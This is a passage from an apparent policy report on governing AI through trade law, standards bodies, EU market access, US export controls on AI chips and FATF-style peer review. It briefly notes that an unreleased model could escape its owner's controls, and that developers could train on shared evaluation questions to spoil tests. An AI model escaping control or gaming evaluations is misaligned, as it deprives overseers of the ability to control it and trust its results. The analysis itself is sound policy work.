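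The panel accepted that definition as an international standard but found that it would not achieve the US objectives. In May 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body reversed the finding that the definition was an international standard, so Mexico could not rely on Article 2.4. The Appellate Body said an international standard must come from a body that has recognised activities in standardisation and is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members.

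The first part of the test is fairly easy to meet. The body can be new, it need not be a formal organisation, and it may have written only one standard. But WTO members should at least have reason to know that it develops standards, and recognition by its own participants may not be enough. The second part is stricter. The body has to be open without discrimination at every stage of a standard's development, so it cannot wait to admit outsiders until its founders have settled the text. The dolphin agreement let new parties join by invitation. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but the Appellate Body held that this would be true only if the invitation were issued automatically once a country expressed interest.

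The Appellate Body based this reading on a decision the members' TBT committee adopted in 2000, which sets out principles for writing international standards, including transparency, impartiality and attention to developing countries. The decision was non-binding, but it acquired legal weight as an agreement about what the treaty means. This is a small example of hardening inside the trade system.

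The United States lost the wider case because its rules treated Mexican tuna less favourably. It revised the rules, and the Appellate Body accepted a later version in 2018.

### The two tests applied to AI

ISO and IEC should easily pass the *Tuna* test because national bodies from most of the world can join and governments have recognised their work for decades. That doesn't mean every ISO/IEC standard on AI would constrain regulators.

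ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, would be a weak basis for a complaint. A country might object that Article 17 of the EU AI Act, on quality management, ignores the standard. Under *Sardines*, it could do so even though the Act is already in force, and the two texts are probably close enough in subject for the standard to be relevant. But the country would have to show that the standard can achieve the Act's aims, which include protecting people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The Commission can already answer that ISO's concept of risk concerns the organisation's own objectives. The country would also have to show that the agreement, which covers only products and the processes for making them, applies to a standard about how a company is run.

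A narrow measurement standard would have more force. Suppose ISO published a method for counting training compute that included only a model's active parameters, and a country banned imports of robots whose AI model exceeded a compute threshold when all parameters were counted. The two methods would contradict each other, as the sardine rules did. The country could keep its threshold, since the standard would not set one, but it would need a good reason to keep its own counting method. Trade law is therefore better suited to spreading methods than to deciding how much risk a country should accept.

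A testing method agreed by a small group of AI institutes would probably fail the *Tuna* test, however good the science. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten members. If it admits only those its members choose to invite, its methods are not international standards under the TBT agreement. Governments could still adopt the methods but could not claim the presumption in Article 2.5, and no other country would have to follow. The institutes could open the network to all WTO members or take a finished method to ISO and IEC. Going to ISO and IEC is slow but legally safer, because an open body would run the standard-writing process from the start.

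The institutes that know most about dangerous capabilities may not want to share test details with every government, but trade law favors open standards bodies, whatever their expertise. Splitting the work would help. ISO could publish how to run and report a test, while the institutes kept the sensitive questions confidential.

### Where trade law stops

The TBT agreement covers goods. It fairly clearly applies to an AI system inside a car, a medical scanner or a robot. A model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service, and WTO members have never settled how to classify software that people download. The rule in the WTO's agreement on services is much weaker. Tribunals take account of international standards when they judge certain domestic requirements, but only in sectors that a country has agreed to open. The stronger TBT duty therefore does not cover many of the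 most capable models.

The TBT agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective. Its preamble, reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, adds that no country should be prevented from protecting its essential security. The WTO's main agreement on goods also has a security exception. In 2019 a panel ruled that tribunals may review a government's use of that exception, which the United States disputes. Governments increasingly describe frontier AI as a security matter, so they could readily cite security to defend departing from a standard on cyberattacks or biological weapons.

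**Source code.** Some newer trade agreements restrict what a regulator can inspect. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020 bars governments from demanding source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import or sale, except for specific investigations, inspections and examinations. It is unclear whether that exception would allow routine checks of every frontier model, or whether "source code" includes model weights. *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites that agreement's digital trade chapter as a model for adding AI provisions to trade deals. Such provisions could align countries' rules, but copying the whole chapter might also limit the tests those rules need. The US withdrew its support for a source-code clause in WTO talks in 2023, partly to keep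 room for regulation at home.

The Appellate Body that decided both cases has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing. The EU, China, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. An AI dispute between the EU and China could therefore still end in a binding decision, while one involving the United States might not.

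The more basic limit is that Article 2.4 of the TBT agreement restrains governments that regulate but does not oblige any government to regulate. A government that has decided to leave AI developers alone, and so has no rules on AI, complies with it. If many countries already regulate, the agreement can bring their methods closer together. Peru used the article to loosen a European rule, and a complaint about AI would most likely come from an exporter that wanted the same.

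### The Brussels effect and its conditions

Market access can reach companies whose own governments don't regulate them. The best-known version is the Brussels effect, the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In its de facto form, companies follow EU rules in other countries although no law there requires it, so the rules bind them in practice. In its de jure form, other governments copy the rules, which then bind companies by law. Neither form gives one state a legal claim against another.

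Before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung tried to predict in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) which parts of the Act would spread abroad. They expected companies to apply European rules outside the EU when five conditions hold: multinational companies serve a large EU market, the rules are stricter than elsewhere, the regulator is competent, customers keep buying despite higher costs or lower quality, and maintaining separate versions is expensive.

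The last condition is often decisive. A company that sells software for managing workers might save €1 million a year in compliance costs by offering a separate version to non-European customers. If that version cost €3 million a year to maintain, the company would sell the European version everywhere. But if the European features also reduced its profit elsewhere by €5 million a year, it would sell two versions.

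The stage of development at which a rule applies also matters. A rule about training data affects a model early, and making two versions might require two training runs. A label on AI-generated images is added at the end, and an engineer can switch it off by country. Siegmann and Anderljung call the more expensive, early split "early forking". They thought worldwide compliance was especially likely for medical devices, some worker management systems and certain legal software, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. They also expected requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity to be followed abroad as well.

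A country may copy an EU law because it thinks the law is good, or adopt it through international negotiations. Its companies may already comply with EU rules and so object less to similar ones at home. The EU may also make access to trade depend on adopting the law.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

Their main forecast, about high-risk systems, cannot be tested yet, because the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 or later. The delay itself counts against two of the five conditions. European rules are less strict for now than they expected, and the late standards suggest that the EU's capacity to regulate AI was weaker than it looked. The evidence so far comes mostly from general-purpose models and from other countries' laws:

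| Form | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| De facto: companies comply elsewhere | Major US developers signed the EU code of practice, and a safety evaluation of a model is useful wherever they sell it | Meta refused the code, and its 2025 licence for Llama 4 withheld the multimodal models from companies based in the EU |
| De jure: governments copy the law | South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, much like the EU's high-risk category | South Korea took its compute threshold from the United States, and Canada's AI bill lapsed |

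The signatures are weaker evidence than they look, because a company that publishes a safety framework for the whole world may be responding to the Seoul pledges or California's law rather than to the EU. A better test would use a duty that only the EU imposes, such as the public summary of a model's training content. If developers also wrote these summaries for models they don't offer in Europe, that would be good evidence of a de facto effect. Even without such an effect, people elsewhere can read what a company publishes for the EU, so public disclosure benefits them more than a confidential filing to the Commission does.

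Meta's licence shows that separating markets can be easy, because a company can exclude a region with a sentence in a contract. The AI Act may not have caused the exclusion, though, since Meta had also complained about uncertainty over European privacy law.

Other governments have adopted the EU's categories more than its strictness. Canada's bill also proposed special duties for high-impact systems, but it died when Parliament was prorogued, as Faveri and colleagues report. In an April 2025 article, they described the UK as avoiding new legislation and leaving AI to existing regulators, and the US federal government as having turned towards AI dominance. Siegmann and Anderljung considered a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to legislate more strictly than the EU. They were right about that, but South Korea's adoption of the American compute threshold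 shows that a lenient rule can spread too.

The de facto effect looks plausible for documents and evaluations but unproven for the design of AI systems. An early sign of failure after December 2027 would be vendors selling compliant hiring or medical products in Europe and cheaper versions without the safeguards everywhere else.

### Regulatory arbitrage

Companies can also respond to strict rules by moving work to a jurisdiction with lighter ones, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) warns of a race to the bottom if avoiding safety tests becomes a competitive advantage. It adds that fragmented rules may strengthen companies that are already powerful, because large firms can afford lawyers for dozens of regimes and small ones cannot.

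The article offers an argument but no figures on how many developers have moved. The risk of relocation depends on a law's scope. A company could avoid a law that applied only where models are trained by moving its laboratory abroad, but it would still be subject to the AI Act if it wanted European customers, because the Act covers foreign providers that put their systems on the EU market. A company could also keep a powerful model for its own use outside Europe and sell nothing in the EU. The EU could then do little to influence that company by restricting market access, although an unreleased model can still escape its controls or help its owner build a more dangerous one.

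### Accepting another country's tests

A developer that sells in many countries may have to prove the same thing to regulators in each one. Mutual recognition agreements reduce this repetition by having each side accept the other's tests or certificates, even if their laws differ. In the usual arrangement, a laboratory in Japan would test a product against EU requirements, and European regulators would accept the result as they would one from a European laboratory. Under a more ambitious agreement, the EU would accept a product because it met Japanese requirements, on the understanding that these protect people equally well.

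The TBT agreement encourages both. Under Article 6, governments should accept foreign test results whenever possible, even if the procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the results offer equivalent assurance. That condition leaves the decision with the importing government. Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows assessment bodies in countries that have an agreement with the EU to do the work of European ones.

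United Nations University wants governments to go further and recognise certificates based on core safety standards from inclusive bodies such as ISO. Developers would keep a "governance passport", an auditable record of how they trained, tested and monitored each model. The record would be useful, but regulators would still need several other things before they could rely on a foreign test:

- a shared method, precise enough that two competent laboratories would reach similar results on the same model;
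- a way to check that the laboratories are competent and independent of the developer, usually through accreditation and repeat visits;
- legal authority at home to accept a foreign certificate;
- a duty to share bad news, such as an incident or a failed retest, and a right to suspend recognition.

Experience with ordinary products suggests that the checking takes longest. A mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States took effect in 1998. Its provisions on telecommunications equipment worked, but those on electrical safety and medical devices never operated as planned. The two sides had to renegotiate the terms for medicines in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration finished assessing the inspectorates of all EU member states only in 2019, even though these regulators were inspecting factories with methods they had used for decades.

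AI testing is harder to share. Results vary with the testers' effort and how much access the developer gave them. Developers also update models often, so a certificate needs to specify the version and the safeguards that were running. If laboratories exchange their test questions too widely, a developer may train on them and spoil the test.

There is also little to recognise yet, because few AI laws require a test by an outside laboratory. A recognition agreement has no practical effect if regulators still repeat every foreign test themselves. Governments could start smaller by having two laboratories test the same model separately and publish how far their results differ.

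## Enforcing compute rules through control of AI chips

An AI developer that sells nothing in Europe can ignore much of European law, but it still needs chips. The United States uses that need to impose rules on companies that never agreed to them, including some with no American customers. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies even when a data centre in Malaysia rents computing power to a company in Beijing.

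### How one state can bind companies abroad

Enforcing compute rules through chips only works if supply is concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train large models. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the fast memory these chips need. A buyer that these companies refuse to serve has few good alternatives.

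US law can also apply to a chip after it leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and some transfers within a foreign country. Its foreign direct product rule extends these controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American software and equipment, so US law can apply even to a chip that never enters the United States.

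In 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Neither company had consented, and no treaty required Taiwan to cooperate. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, although part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone business.

The two main ways BIS can punish foreign companies are blacklisting and fines. Once a company is on the blacklist, called the Entity List, its suppliers need a licence, which BIS often refuses. In January 2026, BIS fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million, according to Crowell & Moring. Exyte's Shanghai affiliate had admitted to causing the transfer of about $2.8 million worth of goods in violation of US export rules.

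A licence can also carry conditions. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the terms in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's gazette, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that, to meet BIS's conditions, the Chinese recipient also has to vet its own customers and users, including those who connect remotely.

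The US government regards all these duties as legally binding. Foreign courts mostly will not enforce them, so a company with no assets in the United States complies mainly because it wants more chips, which makes the rules binding on it in practice.

### From the 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. They covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and kept selling to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later, dropping the connection test and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP). From November 2023, suppliers also needed a licence to provide advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies took delivery.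 BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied to the companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

In December 2024, BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

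The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published five days before it left office in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have sorted countries into tiers and required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). Industry and several allied governments objected. In May 2025, two days before most of the duties would have begun, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

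This left a large gap, because companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent them abroad, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew quickly to serve them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

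### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 BIS released the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The rule formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, and creates two new licence requirements:

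| | Data centre control (section 744.24) | Five-country licence (section 742.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centres anywhere outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | Knowledge that a data centre gives, or will give, companies from China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Sending advanced chips or servers to or within the country, whatever their use |
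| US-headquartered companies | No exemption | Exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports |
| Main other exception | Commercial recommender systems, after a filing with BIS | A few existing licence exceptions |
| How BIS reviews applications | Case by case | Case by case, considering the country's export controls and its cooperation with BIS |

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group. The listed countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company also counts as being from a listed country if its ultimate parent is headquartered there. A recommender system ranks or suggests products or content, such as items on a shopping site. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content.

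Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The supplier needs a licence because the chips are going to Malaysia, even if every customer will be a local bank. If the company later rents 400 of them to a Chinese AI laboratory, it needs authorisation under section 744.24 because those chips total 14.4 million TPP, at about 36,000 each. The chips have not moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. An American operator in Malaysia could receive its chips without the five-country licence but would need the same authorisation to serve the laboratory.

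Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says that the rule also requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only preapproved companies.

The rule also tightens checks on chip designers, since a Chinese company can design its own AI chip and have a foreign factory make it, perhaps through an intermediary. Factories and packaging companies now have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not an AI chip that needs a licence.

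**Customer checks.** BIS expects an exporter to obtain a data centre's screening of its customers and keep records that it can show to BIS. The screening must cover who owns or controls each customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the ownership check is meant to stop companies escaping the rule through spin-offs.

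A customer from an unrestricted country can also create compliance problems for an exporter if it trains models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight points out that exporters therefore have to check how some customers use the computing power as well as who they are.

**Pressure on governments.** BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia has no duty under international law to enforce American rules. But its data centres need American licences to buy AI chips, and BIS will consider Malaysia's cooperation when deciding whether to grant them.

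### What 12 million TPP amounts to

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many developers still use, has a TPP of 15,832. A Chinese company could use 757 of them in one data centre without passing the 12 million TPP limit. With newer hardware, the 334th B200 chip or the fifth of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks would exceed it. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice that limit.

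TPP can be converted into training compute with a few assumptions:

- The company uses 16-bit arithmetic. Dividing 15,832 by 16 gives a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations per second for each H100.
- The chips do useful training work at 40% of that peak, because they spend time moving data and waiting for one another.
- All 758 chips work on one model, day and night, with no failed runs.

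Together the chips then perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. At that rate, a company within the limit would reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP, in about 386 days, but would need more than ten years to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. With 8-bit arithmetic, the chips could work up to twice as fast and reach the EU threshold in about six months.

DeepSeek reported that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The same training would take about five months on 758 chips. The limit would therefore prevent a company from training today's largest models on rented chips, but the company could still train a model that was close to the frontier at the end of 2024.

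A limit on computing speed can treat two companies differently even when they do the same total computation. A company that rented 7,580 chips for under six weeks would do as much training as one that rented 758 for a year, but only the first would exceed the limit and need authorisation. This suits a government that wants to slow a rival down, but it suits safety regulation less well, since two models trained with the same amount of compute may be equally dangerous however long the training took.

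Dividing chips among several sites does not by itself avoid the limit, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together, meaning sites that share resources and work as a unit. A company could probably still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators and run different experiments with each. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have never left the country.

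### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

Congress gave BIS power over exports, and renting out a chip is not obviously an export. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it clearer authority over cloud computing. The bill has not become law, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without it. BIS's best argument is that the rule is an ordinary end-use control, because it regulates the chips and what their holders do with them.

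BIS also claims that part of the restriction has applied since 2023. It now reads its rule from that year as requiring a licence for chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, a data centre with 600 H100s and a single Chinese customer may need a licence even though it has only 9.5 million TPP. BIS advises that companies that broke the 2023 rule "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims contestable, which seems fair given BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing.

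A company that already provides more than the limit has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which existing prohibition such a licence would lift. A foreign operator could perhaps win in court on that point and still lose its supply of chips, so many operators will comply.

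### Supplier clubs without a treaty

One country's export controls work better if other supplier countries adopt them too. Governments have coordinated such controls for decades through groups based on political commitments instead of treaties. Members agree on a common list of sensitive goods, and each decides under its own law whether to license a sale.

| Club | Members | Goods covered | Example of a veto or a breakdown |
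|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed after India's 1974 nuclear test | 48 governments | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | China kept supplying reactors to Pakistan after joining in 2004, claiming that an earlier deal allowed it |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 35 countries | Missiles, large drones and their parts | The United States relaxed its own reading of the rules in 2020 to make it easier to sell some large drones |
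| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) | 42 countries | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics | Russia has blocked many updates since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 |

These lists can become binding law for companies. The European Union, for example, copies them into its regulation on dual-use goods, which exporters in every member state must follow. The governments have few obligations to one another. A club member that approves a sale the others dislike may face complaints, but the clubs have no court and no fixed penalty.

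The three export-control clubs decide by consensus, so one member can block a new item from the list. This is a serious problem for chips, because the technology changes every year and Russia belongs to all three. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, belongs to none. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands worked around Wassenaar in 2023 by each adopting national controls on chipmaking equipment. In 2024 the United States exempted countries that had adopted equivalent controls from some of its licence requirements.

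A smaller group of supplier countries that copy one another's control lists is the more promising model for AI chips. Total processing performance (TPP) already gives them a common measure. The Pax Silica declarations, in which the United States and its partners promise to cooperate on technology supply chains, might help to form such a group. Each member would still have to consider the controls worth the lost sales, and the arrangement would quickly collapse if the largest member began to license sales that it asked the others to refuse.

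### Whether chip controls can carry safety standards

The United States has mostly used chip controls to keep computing power from particular countries. A government could also use them to require safe conduct, for example by allowing chip sales only to developers that publish a safety framework, pass an agreed evaluation or protect their model weights. The Diffusion Rule took a step in this direction by offering companies and countries access to large clusters if they were "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

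The January 2026 policy on sales to China shows that licences can carry detailed conditions, including independent laboratory tests. But the tests cover the chips, not the models that customers train on them, and the cap on shipments protects American buyers' supply. The November rule then abolished a special authorisation that the Diffusion Rule had offered to approved data centres. So the United States has tightened its controls on access while dropping one of the better ways to attach security standards to them.

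Customer checks may be easier to adapt. Data centres already have to establish who owns their customers. They could also record how much computing power each customer used for training and report any run above an agreed threshold. Under the American state laws, a developer counts its own training compute and need not publish the result. A cloud company's billing records would give regulators an independent figure. The Biden administration proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify foreign customers and report their large training runs, but did not finish the rule before leaving office.

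There are three difficulties with going further:

- Export licences do not apply to sales within the United States, where most of the leading developers have their data centres. American export conditions would therefore bind foreign laboratories while leaving OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone.
- A chip works for years after the sale. If the buyer later abandons its safety promises, the government can refuse new chips but may not be able to stop the old ones.
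- Foreign buyers may see a safety condition as a trade weapon, particularly while Washington opposes global AI rules and has no federal safety standard of its own to point to.

The last objection would be weaker if several supplier countries used a standard written by an open body such as ISO, and if their own developers had to follow it too. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all control important parts of the supply chain, but they have shown little sign of wanting to use that control to enforce such a standard.

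### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would help enforce a licence after delivery. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. If a reply comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would take at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since a congested network could also cause it. Several servers in different places would narrow down the chip's location.

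Location checks show where a chip is but not who is using it, so a chip that stays in Malaysia while a Chinese company rents it would pass every test. The checks help against smuggling, but governments also need customer checks to prevent remote access. Smugglers might also get around location checks by extracting a chip's key, or by disconnecting the chip if the government doesn't require it to stop working after a missed check. Foreign buyers would have good reason to worry about this shutoff mechanism.

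The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to put location verification on advanced chips. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, including the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Some checks are already possible without either bill. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software to help customers monitor their chips, including the chips' location. The US government has also reportedly hidden trackers in some shipments (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). These trackers can help investigators catch smugglers, but they don't regularly show regulators where all the chips are.

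In July 2025, China's internet regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips when it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A verification system that foreign experts could inspect might reduce suspicion of back doors, though probably not for a government that already wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

### Smuggling, rented chips and substitutes

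Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. The central figure is about 185 times the number of H100s that the new limit allows. With a range this wide, a government can hardly tell whether its controls are working.

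Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, shows the problem on a larger scale. It bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals. US officials suspect that some chips reached China, which Megaspeed denies. As of mid-November, BIS had not put the company on the Entity List.

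Renting chips remotely may soon matter more than smuggling them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. If the estimate is right, the November rule addresses a large part of China's supply, but China would keep most of its capacity even if the rule worked perfectly.

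Chinese companies also had plenty of warning. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* described a draft rule in July 2025, 16 months before BIS issued the final version. By early November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres. The 90-day deadline limits the benefit, since an existing contract does not exempt a data centre from needing a licence.

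Chinese manufacturers are the main long-term alternative. DeepSeek plans to train its next large model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target of 2027. Huawei says a 950 can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. This gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 8,000, about half that of an H100 and less than a quarter that of a B200. Huawei can compensate by connecting more chips, but this uses more electricity and makes the engineering more difficult.

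Huawei's capacity to make AI chips is uncertain. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. It may not meet that target, but the plan suggests that its capacity is rising quickly.

Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would hurt the United States. The usual version of this argument is that every chip China cannot buy or rent creates demand for a Chinese one. This argument is stronger over ten years than over two, because limited equipment and memory keep Chinese factories from making many more chips in the short run, even if orders rise. Over time, though, steady demand pays for better factories, and withholding foreign chips cannot bind a country that no longer needs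 them. Each restriction may therefore shorten the period in which control of chips can be used to enforce compute rules.

### Responses from China and the host countries

China immediately rejected the November rule. Its foreign ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the US persisted but also asked for talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

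The threat is credible because China processes most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic products. In October 2025 Beijing announced export controls that would have covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover some foreign products made with American technology. Beijing suspended the controls for a year after a trade truce with the United States. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* noted in November 2026 that the truce was due to expire in January.

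The United States made a concession at the same time. In September 2025 it had extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies. About six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended that rule for a year, starting on 10 November. Two governments that can each cut off something the other needs may restrain each other more than they restrain AI developers.

In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of American AI chips. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would also have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A requirement that began as American pressure may therefore become Malaysian law. It would then bind companies in Malaysia even if they bought their chips elsewhere, and it might survive a change of policy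 in Washington.

Host governments also have reasons to avoid strict enforcement. Data centres bring investment, and Chinese customers provide much of the demand. A government could announce disclosure rules to keep receiving American licences, then enforce the rules lightly. Inspections, published totals that match known imports, or a penalty against a large operator would be useful evidence of real enforcement.

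### Reversal by the next administration

The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations for 22 months without binding anyone. The executive branch issued both that rule and the November rule without a vote in Congress, and a later administration could repeal the November rule the same way. The current administration has itself changed direction, approving sales of H200 chips to China in January 2026 and restricting rented chips in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

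Frequent changes make the rule less effective as well as less legally secure. A data centre operator that expects the next government to lift the limit may delay expensive customer checks, and a Chinese laboratory may rent just enough chips to keep working until then. A statute would last longer, and matching laws in several supplier countries would be even harder to undo.

The deadline of 17 February 2027 is an early test of the rule. If large operators apply for licences or end contracts with Chinese customers, the rule is affecting their behaviour. If BIS extends the deadline, grants most applications without conditions or trades the rule away in talks with Beijing, foreign companies will learn that they can safely treat the next American limit as temporary.

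## Monitoring and penalising states without a treaty body

American chip controls depend on one government, which can reverse them. In banking and aviation, many regulators and companies apply penalties separately, so no single government can end them. The banking penalties exist even though the rules behind them create no legal obligations between states.

### How the Financial Action Task Force works

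The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money. It has no founding treaty, and its 40 Recommendations are soft law. They set out what a country's laws and institutions should do, such as criminalise money laundering and terrorist financing, make banks check who their customers are, and set up an office to receive reports of suspicious transactions. FATF has only about 40 members, but other countries commit to the Recommendations through nine regional bodies, and the whole network covers more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF, 2026).

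FATF applies the Recommendations through peer review:

1. **Evaluation.** Experts from other governments and international bodies study the country's laws and then visit. They rate the laws against each Recommendation and separately rate how well the system works in practice.
2. **Warning.** A country with enough failing ratings automatically becomes eligible for listing. It gets some time to improve first.
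3. **Grey list.** If it does too little, FATF publicly names it as a jurisdiction "under increased monitoring". The country agrees to an action plan with deadlines, and comes off the list after it completes the plan and passes another visit.
4. **Blacklist.** For the worst cases FATF asks governments to require extra checks on transactions or to impose countermeasures.

On 30 October 2026 FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar stayed on the blacklist. Bulgaria is an EU member, and FATF has also listed Greece and Turkey in the past, so having powerful allies doesn't guarantee an exemption.

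### Why banks do the punishing

Grey-listing does not prohibit anything. National Law Review explains that American banks' duties come from American law, and that a listing does not by itself require extra checks on every customer connected to the country. But the law requires banks to assess their customers' risk. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau also tells banks to consider FATF's position when they review their policies.

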